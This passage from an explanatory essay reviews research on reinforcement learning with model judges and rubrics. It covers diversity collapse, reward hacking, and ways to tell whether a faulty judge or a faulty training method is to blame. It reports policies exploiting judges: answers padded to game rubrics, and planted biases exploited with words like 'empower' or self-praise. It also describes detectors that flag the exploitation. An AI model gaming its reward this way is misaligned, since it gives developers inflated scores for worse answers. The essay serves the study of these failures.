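The best results for a stronger judge in either study came on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, where the untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. A larger policy did not make up for a weak judge, since policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini at similar, increasing rates.

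The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agreed with one another in comparable studies. The same check shows again how little a static score reveals. On a scale that weights passes and fails equally, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 against the medical experts, and the strong judge scored 80.2. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, so a developer might well have accepted the four-point loss.

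The weak judge made mistakes about seven times as often as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. Across 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, both judges accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. Story rubrics would presumably lead to similar errors. For example, a judge might credit any twist when the rubric required one that the opening had prepared.

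Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample some answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without it. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising. This gives a developer a reason to stop training, but the check can't reveal an omission in the rubric because it measures only progress towards the rubric's criteria.

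### When the rubric omits what matters

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew to nearly three times their original length. Mahmoud and colleagues link these changes to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should include and under 9% on errors and faults it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be padded, misleading or irrelevant.

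The comparison without a rubric still had criteria. The panel was told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians and give more weight to faults, which fits the explanation. Each configuration had only one training run.

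*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine but attributes it partly to how the reward adds up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easy, minor criteria. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met a whole group recovered about a third of the lost quality, so some of the loss came from the weighted sum rather than from missing criteria.

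A stronger judge helped even with this fault. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical runs, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in the science runs. Quality still fell, and it might fall even with a perfect judge, because that judge would still apply the same rubric.

### Rubrics for writing

The reversal may not carry over to fiction, where there are no medical facts to get wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained a policy on writing tasks with an ordinary weighted rubric. Two model judges that were given no rubric preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in at least 98% of pairs. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), professional human annotators also preferred fiction from a rubric-trained policy 70.5% of the time over fiction from the original model.

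Results for academic prose are less encouraging. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had model judges compare sections of research papers written by experts with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. Judges that simply chose which text was better preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When they used rubrics written by a language model, they scored the AI version higher every time. The paper assumes that the experts wrote better. That may not be true of every section, but the rubric scores could all be right only if no expert wrote the better version of any section.

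The omission that Mahmoud and colleagues describe is hard to repair for repetition. A careful judge can confirm that a lighthouse story has the vivid detail its rubric requires, such as lamp oil and salt, but a rubric can't list in advance every phrase that the policy might come to overuse. The preferences for rubric-trained writing also don't show whether the winning stories resembled one another, since each comparison covered two answers to one prompt.

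## Collapse that occurs even when the judge is sound

A policy trained against a judge that made no errors would have nothing to hack, but it might still write the same few stories. Several papers argue that reinforcement learning narrows a model's output however good the judge is. If they are right, better judges alone won't end the repetition in AI fiction.

### Mathematics as a control

Nobody has a perfect judge of stories, but a short program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost without error. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a policy's attempts still become less varied under this training, a biased judge can't be the reason.

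The usual measure is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its Pass@1 and Pass@256 are both 50%. Another model solves each problem in one attempt out of ten on average. Its Pass@1 is 10%, but its Pass@256 is almost 100% because its attempts differ. When Pass@1 rises and Pass@256 falls, a model has become more reliable on some problems and stopped finding the answer to others.

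Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern as frequent. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained the model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows average results on two of the harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

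| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 passes barely improved accuracy and lowered Pass@256 by 4.6 points. Stopping after five passes would have avoided that drop, but Pass@256 had already fallen by 4.5 points by then.

The policy learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the original could solve. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on problems the policy can already solve. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise Pass@256 and mostly concentrates the policy on its most common solution. When they updated the policy only on problems with no correct rollout, Pass@256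 rose above its starting level on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or data.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller check on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while Pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The Pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

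### An optimum that keeps old favourites

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the training objective. Even a policy that optimised this objective perfectly could produce output with little variety. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they write that this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

One cause of collapse is a weak KL penalty, which turns a small difference in reward into an enormous difference in probability. Even if a judge is right that one lighthouse story is only a tenth of a point better than another, the optimal policy will almost never produce the second.

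The other route applies when good answers all earn the same reward, as they do in mathematics. The reward terms in the formula for the optimum then cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives good answer A 45% of the time, good answer B 3% of the time, and bad answers otherwise. If good answers get a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives A about 94% of the time and B about 6%. A is still 15 times as common as B. Lowering $\beta$ further makes bad answers even rarer but doesn't change this ratio.

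The phrase "designed to mode collapse" in the paper's title slightly overstates this case. B's share has doubled, and the mix of good answers is exactly as varied as before. The objective doesn't correct the reference model's existing narrowness. This optimum also can't explain a fall in Pass@k on the training problems, because it makes every correct answer more probable. Chen and colleagues measured their fall in Pass@k on other problems and trained without a KL penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to their run.

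In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains how a penalised run could still lose variety. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its bad answers removed and its good ones in their old proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, in which case training can only approximate it. Dymetman compares two approximations in a toy example with three good answers. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the old proportions among the good answers, while the other is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. With his numbers, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

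### Paying more for rare good answers

If the objective is the problem, changing the rewards can change where it leads. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The program sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor $z$ the good answer in the batch that the reference model finds most probable. Every answer $y$ above the threshold then gets the reward

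$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

and answers below it keep their ordinary reward. In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B is 15 times rarer, so it gets $1 + 0.1 \times \log 15$, or about 1.27. That is just enough to cancel A's head start, and the new optimum gives each about half the time.

They tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both equally. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers in nearly equal shares. The ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula predicts. At the exact optimum, the ratio of 2s to 1s should have matched the untrained model's, so 1 should have remained more common. In a few runs, 2 apparently became the dominant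 answer instead.

In a second test, closer to writing, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a reward model as the judge, then evaluated its answers to separate creative prompts, using a different reward model to score quality. They added MARA to RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. Without MARA, RLOO did about as well as GRPO.

| | Outside reward | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning | Variety of wording |
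|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 | 0.413 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 | 0.497 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 | 0.543 |
| MARA, KL in the opposite direction | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 | 0.568 |

The better MARA run beat GRPO on both quality and the number of functionally distinct answers, each by a little under two standard errors. It did not restore the variety of meaning, which fell in every trained model. Ordinary GRPO training hardly changed the number of distinct answers and made the wording more varied, so MARA had much less collapse to undo on creative prompts than in the numbers test.

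Long texts could also make the method erratic. If two good 500-token stories differ by 0.2 in average log-probability per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 100, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the less probable story gets 10 extra points. Only the judge's threshold would then keep the method from heavily rewarding strange wording.

### How a common answer pulls ahead

Sinha and colleagues study the path that training takes instead of its destination. They reduce the policy to a choice among a few outcomes, each with an adjustable score, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does for its next token. The policy produces outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, and each time it does, the update pushes the score in proportion to the advantage $a_i$. On average the score therefore moves at the rate $p_i a_i$, and the ratio between two outcomes changes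 according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2 and the bad one has −0.8. The first good outcome's logit rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ and the second's at $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The gap between them therefore grows at a rate of 0.04, although the judge rates them equally. The policy then samples the first outcome more often, so training reinforces it more.

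Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under any objective that maximises expected reward, even when rewards are tied, because small differences in probability always exist. Their equation doesn't quite support this. If all three outcomes earned 1, every advantage would be zero, and exact updates would leave the probabilities unchanged, however unequal they were.

The gap between good outcomes widens only while bad outcomes still have some probability. In the example, the advantage of a good outcome equals the probability of the bad one, so the gap widens more slowly as that probability falls toward zero. Solving the equation for these starting values gives the following course, with training time in arbitrary units.

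| Time | First good outcome | Second good outcome | Bad outcome | Rate of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.040 |
| 13 | 67% | 29% | 5% | 0.018 |
| 59 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0.006 |
| 570 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0008 |

Sinha and colleagues are right that, in this example, the drift never stops and the first outcome would take over completely given unlimited time. But they describe the ratio as growing exponentially, and here it grows more and more slowly. Going from 78% to 90% takes almost nine times as long as reaching 78%, so a run of ordinary length could end with both outcomes still common.

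They also say that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but this is true only if the penalty is included in the advantages, where each outcome's reward becomes $r_i - \beta\log(p_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$. An outcome that has gained on its rival relative to the reference model then gets a lower reward than the rival, which pulls its probability back down. If the example starts at the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the two good outcomes end at 62.5% and 37.5%, keeping their initial 5 to 3 ratio. The two papers are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe where a penalised run should settle, while the other paper describes the feedback loop that occurs with no penalty, or before a weak one has had time to act.

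The loop also depends on how the updates are modelled. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model GRPO updates as changing each outcome's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, without the extra factor of $p_i$. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally good outcomes then stays constant. Neither version exactly describes a real language model, because each weight update changes the probabilities of many texts at once.

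### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor $p_i$ by dividing each reward by the outcome's share of its group, which they call inverse probability scaling. Suppose ten of 16 rollouts give good answer A, four give good answer B and two are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives A and B the same advantage of 0.125, but A's total is larger because it appears more often. With the scaling, each A gets a reward of $1/0.625 = 1.6$ and each B gets $1/0.25 = 4$. The group mean is 2, so A's advantage is −0.4 and B's is +2. Training then makes A less likely until B has caught up. In the idealised version, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

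They tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them listed. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained policy found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains with an exact grader are good evidence that ordinary GRPO was missing valid answers. On the causal graphs, though, the result depended on the settings. With groups of four, the scaled version found only 17.6%, because four samples give little information about how common an answer is.

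The results on molecules are harder to interpret. On one drug-design task, the standard method found only one good molecule in 5,000 attempts, while the scaled version found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same standard method on a task of the same name, it found its first hundred good molecules in only about 1,400 attempts. The set-ups may differ, but at least some of the gap between the standard and scaled methods probably comes from an unusually weak baseline.

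The scaling also needs a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome. A program can check whether two causal graphs match, but somebody would have to decide what makes two stories the same. Sixteen stories will all differ in wording, so if the program compared texts directly, each would have a share of 1/16 and the scaling would multiply every reward by the same number.

Reward model scores raise another difficulty, because only the differences between them are meaningful. If two stories score 12.4 and 11.8, probabilities proportional to reward are 51% and 49%. Subtracting 11 from both scores changes the probabilities to 64% and 36%, even though the judge's preferences stay the same.

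### Luck, and nothing to undo it

Training estimates each update from a handful of rollouts, so chance can make one of two equally good, equally probable answers more probable than the other. Exact updates would keep them equally probable. Suppose A and B are equally probable correct answers, and a group of eight rollouts happens to contain four As, two Bs and two wrong answers. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25, so the advantages total 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. A is then slightly more likely to appear in the next group.

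*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) showed this collapse in a toy model with three correct outputs. Even when all the outputs began equally probable, GRPO collapsed onto a single, arbitrary correct output. An answer that becomes rare enough is effectively lost, because GRPO seldom samples it and so seldom reinforces it. For example, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

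*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the process to genetic drift, in which one gene variant takes over a population by luck without being any better. The random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so they are about half as large in groups of 64 as in groups of 16. Drift would explain the runs in which Qwen settled on the number 2.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model after chance has led it to favour certain answers. Lochab and colleagues prove that without the penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same maximum reward, however many different answers it gives. The objective then doesn't favour a repetitive policy, but it can't restore lost variety either. According to Dymetman, some recent work recommends dropping the penalty for long reasoning as needlessly cautious. Chen and colleagues, Lochab and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues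 (for *LongWriter-Zero*) all trained without it.

Keeping the KL penalty does not always prevent collapse either. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models on mathematics with GRPO and four variants, one of which added a KL penalty. With every recipe, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly, and they link the drop to a loss of distinct ways of solving a problem. They prove that a fixed penalty fails when the best strategy earns enough more reward than the others, relative to $\beta$. This is the weak-penalty case again, and the theorem does not cover strategies that earn equal rewards. They also expect an occasional run to escape collapse, since their main result holds only with high probability.

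### How much of this applies to stories

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and molecules. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of how post-training affects variety rarely look at creative writing. Repeating the mathematics control on fiction would require a perfect judge of fiction.

One result shows that training on checkable tasks need not make stories less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared several models trained from the same base, and the one that went straight to reinforcement learning kept about 100% of the base model's variety on r/WritingPrompts requests. Its stories won only about half of their quality comparisons, which fits the paper's observation that no part of the model's reward concerned creative writing. The models that also went through other kinds of training lost most of their variety earlier,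 one during fine-tuning on example answers and another during training on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues also found that Tulu 3's poems lost the most variety during fine-tuning on examples. None of these results show what happens when a sound judge rewards the stories themselves.

There is reason to expect the drift to be stronger for stories than for mathematics. In mathematics it fades as the policy stops making mistakes, because eight correct answers all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. A story judge gives graded scores, so a group of 16 stories will rarely all tie. The advantages therefore persist, and training keeps reinforcing whichever good stories happen to be sampled.

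Graded scores can also let a common story gain on a better one. Suppose the policy writes a decent story half the time, an excellent one 5% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and a fair judge scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. The mean score is 0.5. Under the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the update is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$ for the decent story and $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ for the excellent one. Exact updates would eventually correct this, but by then the excellent story may have become too rare for the policy to sample.

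Stories, however, can vary in many more ways than a choice among three outcomes. The policy could settle on a single plot and still vary its names, settings and sentences, and most of the measurements described here would not detect the repeated plot. The chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, which comes closest to a test on prose, found only mild narrowing after GRPO, and its judge was an ordinary reward model that may have had its own biases.

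These mechanisms also work on one prompt at a time. They can explain why a policy tells nearly the same lighthouse story whenever someone asks for one. They don't explain as well why a phrase from that story also appears in a story about a divorce, since chance would normally favour different phrases on different prompts. For the phrase to appear in both, the reference model would have to favour it on both prompts already, or a habit learned on one prompt would have to spread to the other through the shared weights.

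## How to tell a faulty judge from a faulty training method

Suppose a trained policy ends both a story about a lighthouse and a story about a divorce with "Somewhere, a dog barked." The line appears in 4% of the reference model's stories and 60% of the trained policy's. The judge may have scored stories with this line higher, or the training method may have made the line more common even though the judge's scores didn't favor it.

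Often the two causes combine. The judge determines which feature gains, and the objective determines how much. Rearranging the earlier formula for a feature's odds gives the bonus that would account for the dog:

$$\delta = \beta\,\log\frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}/(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The odds rose from 1:24 to 3:2, a factor of 36. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.36 points is enough to cause that increase. Either halving the bonus or doubling $\beta$ would cut the share from 60% to 20%, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the habit comes from the judge. A developer can instead ask whether the judge gives the line points that readers wouldn't, and whether training also spreads habits that earn no points.

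### Six tests

The table shows what to expect for the dog under each cause. It assumes that the reference model gives its most common name to 12% of heroines, and that the scores in a group have a standard deviation of one point, so dividing by the standard deviation has no effect. Only the last two tests need a new training run.

| Test | If the judge favours the line | If only the method is at fault | What could mislead |
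|---|---|---|---|
| Count the line in earlier versions of the model and in its training examples | About 4% until reinforcement learning | The same | The examples may carry another model's habits |
| Score stories with and without the line | The line adds about 0.36 | No consistent difference | The edit may change more than the line |
| Have the judge pick the best of 16 stories by the reference model | About 70 of 1,000 winners have the line | About 40 of 1,000 | Picking is a much weaker pressure than training |
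| Check a feature that the judge ignores, such as the heroine's name | The top name stays near 12% | The top name becomes much more common | The name may accompany something the judge rewards |
| Keep the algorithm and change the judge | The line stays near 4% | This line or another one spreads | Both judges may like the line |
| Keep the judge and change the algorithm | The line spreads again, perhaps less far | The line stays near 4% under some algorithms | Both algorithms may pursue the same objective |

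### Counting the line before reinforcement learning

Counting how often the line appears at earlier stages of training can rule out both the judge and the training method as causes, but it can't show which of the two is at fault. If the reference model already ended 55% of its stories with the dog, reinforcement learning added very little. The prompts and sampling settings have to be the same at every stage, because more cautious sampling alone makes common phrases more frequent.

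Studies often skip this step. *Narrative Flattening* points out that the few that examine fiction typically compare a base model with one finished model, so they can't show when the variety disappeared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traced variety through each stage in two lines of the open model Olmo 3, which went through the same sequence of training methods with different data. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

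| | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Someone who compared only the first and last models might have blamed reinforcement learning, which did almost none of the damage. The examples for Think came from just two models, while those for Instruct came from several, which probably explains part of the difference. (Instruct also started from Think's fine-tuned version, so its smaller loss at that stage is really a partial recovery.)

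The choice of measure also matters. On requests from r/WritingPrompts, 16 stories by the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 by either finished model were about as varied as 2.6. Yet a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, so a developer who tracked only vocabulary would have concluded that the stories were becoming more diverse.

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can correct either error. It therefore helps to count how often the dog appears in the example stories as well as in the fine-tuned model's stories. If 4% of the examples contain it and the fine-tuned model writes it 30% of the time, fine-tuning has exaggerated it. If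 30% of the examples contain it too, the model has only learned what it was shown. If another model wrote the examples, a judge used to train that model might still be responsible.

### Adding and removing the line

The developer can measure the judge's preference directly by deleting the dog from 200 stories, inserting it into 200 others, and having the judge score every version. If the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of one point, the average over all 400 has a standard error of 0.05, so a bonus of 0.36 would be obvious. The developer should also have readers compare some of the pairs, because if they like the dog as much as the judge does, the judge has made no error about individual stories.

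Adding or deleting a last line about a dog can change the score for reasons unrelated to the dog. Deleting the line may leave a story without an ending, and adding it may spoil an ending that worked. If a control line such as "Somewhere, a door slammed" raises the score by the same amount in the same places, the judge rewards a distant noise at the end of a story.

Finding no difference doesn't prove the judge is sound either. The dog may have spread because it tends to appear in quiet night scenes that the judge rewards, much as the present tense spread alongside the held breath. Deleting one line leaves the rest of the scene in place, so the judge still rewards it.

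### Picking the best of 16

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several texts for each prompt and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The model's weights don't change, so anything the winners have in common must come from the model or the judge. If a dog appears in a larger share of the winning stories than of all the stories generated, the judge favours either the dog or something that tends to appear with it.

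The effect will be small. With a bonus of 0.36 and 16 stories per prompt, the share of dog stories rises from 4% to about 7%. This is still detectable, because 1,000 winners would include about 70 dog stories instead of 40, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 52. But a developer who expected 60% would wrongly conclude that the judge was not at fault. Picking the best of 16 can make a story at most 16 times as probable, a limit that training doesn't have.

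Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They then used the same reward model both to supply the rewards for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives, and to pick the best of 16 summaries by the fine-tuned model.

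When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post, the PPO policy's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. When they took one summary of each of 500 posts, the PPO policy's summaries varied only slightly less, and the best-of-16 summaries varied at least as much as the fine-tuned model's. They conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop across posts. The methods did not differ meaningfully on a measure based on how often the summaries implied or contradicted one another.

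This is decent evidence that PPO helped make summaries of different posts more alike, but PPO lost far more variety among repeated summaries of the same post. They report no best-of-16 figures for repeated summaries, so the comparison can't show whether the reward model caused that larger loss. Best-of-16 is also a gentler form of optimisation than PPO, although GPT-4 rated its summaries higher. A similar test of instruction following showed no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts, and they would have the same problem with stories.

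### A feature that the judge ignores

A heroine's name makes a good control if the judge ignores it. The developer can check this by changing the name in finished stories and scoring them again. If the scores don't change but the most common name goes from 12% of stories to 50% during training, the judge can't have caused the increase by directly rewarding the name.

One possible cause is the random drift that *Rate or Fate?* describes, which grows with the learning rate, the setting for how far each update moves the policy. The developer can check for drift by repeating the run with a different random seed. Drift might lead the policy to "Mara" in one run and "Edith" in the next, while a preference that the developer had missed would lead it to the same name each time.

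The narrowing may also have spread from other prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a policy gave fewer different answers than the base model to reasoning questions it had not yet solved. Wrong answers earn nothing under this kind of training, so training on those questions had never favoured one answer over another. The paper attributes the narrowing to training on solved questions, which also affected the policy's answers to unsolved ones. Similarly, a bonus that applied only to romances could narrow a policy's horror stories, so narrowing in an unrewarded feature doesn't prove that the judge is sound.

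The nearest experiment in fiction is *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*. It found that emotional arcs (how a story's mood rises and falls) and types of opening became less varied even under methods designed to preserve diversity. Earlier work had mostly assessed such methods by varied wording or numerical measures of meaning, so a method that preserves the kinds of variety being measured may not preserve other kinds.

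If the paper is right in its preliminary diagnosis that the model exploited the judge's preferences, then the judge favored some story arcs over others. But the range of arcs could also narrow by chance, even with a judge that had no preference among them, if the training method did nothing to preserve variety. To tell which happened, one could rewrite the same stories with different arcs and see whether the scores change, then repeat the training and see whether the same arcs become dominant again.

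### Planting a known bias in the judge

Training a second policy with a different judge shows whether the dog depends on the original judge. If the judge uses a rubric, the developer should change only the model or only the criteria, since either can be at fault. The new judge's scores should be about as spread out as the old one's, because doubling the spread has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The developer should also run the training more than once with each judge, since the joke-writing policy switched from the devil to a cat without any change of judge.

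The new judge will have unknown preferences of its own. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in CHERRL, the test environment in which a bonus for self-praise made a policy worse at following instructions. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and another checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. They measure quality by the rubric score alone, although the judge that gives it may have biases too. On a sample of answers, that judge's scores differed from two of the researchers' scores by 0.095 on average.

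Each run had one of four planted biases, towards particular words, a polite closing, a fixed format or praise for the answer itself. There were eight runs, because each bias was tested on two sets of tasks, general instructions and health questions. The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of them. In one of the instruction runs, answers filled up with the word "empower", and in a health run they began to end with phrases like "feel free". Within each set of tasks, the policy, the algorithm and the rubric judge were the same for both kinds of bias, so the bonus determined which habit developed.

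In the other two runs, the bonus had no visible effect. The policy didn't learn to use the polite closing in the instruction tasks or the fixed format in the health tasks, probably because it hardly ever produced them. So a judge can strongly prefer a feature that the policy never learns to use. If the dog doesn't appear in a new run, the new judge might still score it as highly as the old one did.

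Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the step when the reward had risen clearly above the rubric score and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers. They also compared the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio below 1 means that good answers contained the feature less often than poor ones.

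| Tasks | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Odds ratio in early answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

Within each set of tasks, exploitation began later when the feature was less correlated with good answers. Three runs per set are too few to rule out other explanations, but the pattern makes sense because training for quality also makes the features that accompany it more common.

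A larger bonus also made exploitation start earlier. For particular words in the health tasks, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. But the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whatever the bonus. The policy produced this format in only 66% of attempts even when prompted to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. How fast a habit spreads therefore depends partly on how reliably the policy can produce it.

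### Finding when the habit began

Outside an experiment, nobody knows which feature to count. Wang and colleagues built a detector for this situation, an AI agent that reads the training log and can run its own analyses. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and checks the training steps in between to find when the change began.

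The best version placed the start of exploitation within the reference range in four of the six runs, and five and six steps too early in the other two. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found exploitation in all six, but with the Opus model it put the start of the format habit at step 121 instead of 301 or later. A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 steps and considered each step separately, so, like a judge, it had no earlier answers to compare with. It flagged nothing in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help.

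The detector was better at identifying when the habits began than what they were. It labelled the polite closings "meta-commentary padding" and attributed the "feel free" habit to length, even though it cited that phrase as evidence. A developer who trusted such a label would test the wrong feature in matched texts. The policy exploited the judge in all six runs, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

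### Changing the algorithm

If the dog spreads under two quite different algorithms with the same judge, the judge is the more likely cause. But the algorithms need to have different objectives. If the objective itself is at fault, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, replacing GRPO with PPO while keeping the same rewards and weak KL penalty could produce the same collapse twice and make the judge look responsible.

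Raising $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, changes the objective but doesn't always make outputs more varied. When Kirk and colleagues raised it, summaries of the same post became less varied. Policies should also be compared at similar levels of reward, because a policy that has barely been trained will show little effect from either the judge or the training method.

A different algorithm may also narrow the output. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that GRPO, DPO and STaR each reduce variety in a different way. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own successful answers. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a judge to score new ones.

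Training on such pairs gives the clearest example of a fault in the method. *ECHO* (2026) found that the amount of collapse varied greatly with the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, even when the preferences were the same. These formulas mainly reward a gap between the preferred and the rejected text. If a shift inside the network makes the same token more likely in both texts, the gap barely changes, so training does little to stop the shift. Once that token becomes more likely than those the base model would have predicted, the policy's vocabulary collapses. Hiding the shift from the loss and penalising it directly prevented this, even with three times the base amount of training.

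The models could still tell preferred from rejected texts in pairs they had not seen. The runs that did so more accurately tended to get lower marks from an outside judge, with a correlation of −0.78. Most settings had only one run, but they covered 17 families of base models. The preferences stayed the same while the amount of collapse changed, so bad preferences can't explain the change.

### Sorting changes by the direction of the scores

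The standard test for reward hacking is whether the reward rises while an outside score falls. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) extends this test to every combination of rises and falls. The study used small policies, about the size of GPT-2, and compared their answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. The training reward model scored the answers, and two outside judges, Claude and an OpenAI model, rated their helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for the most aggressive run, which used PPO without a KL penalty.

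| Reward model's score | Claude's score | Abahana's term | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
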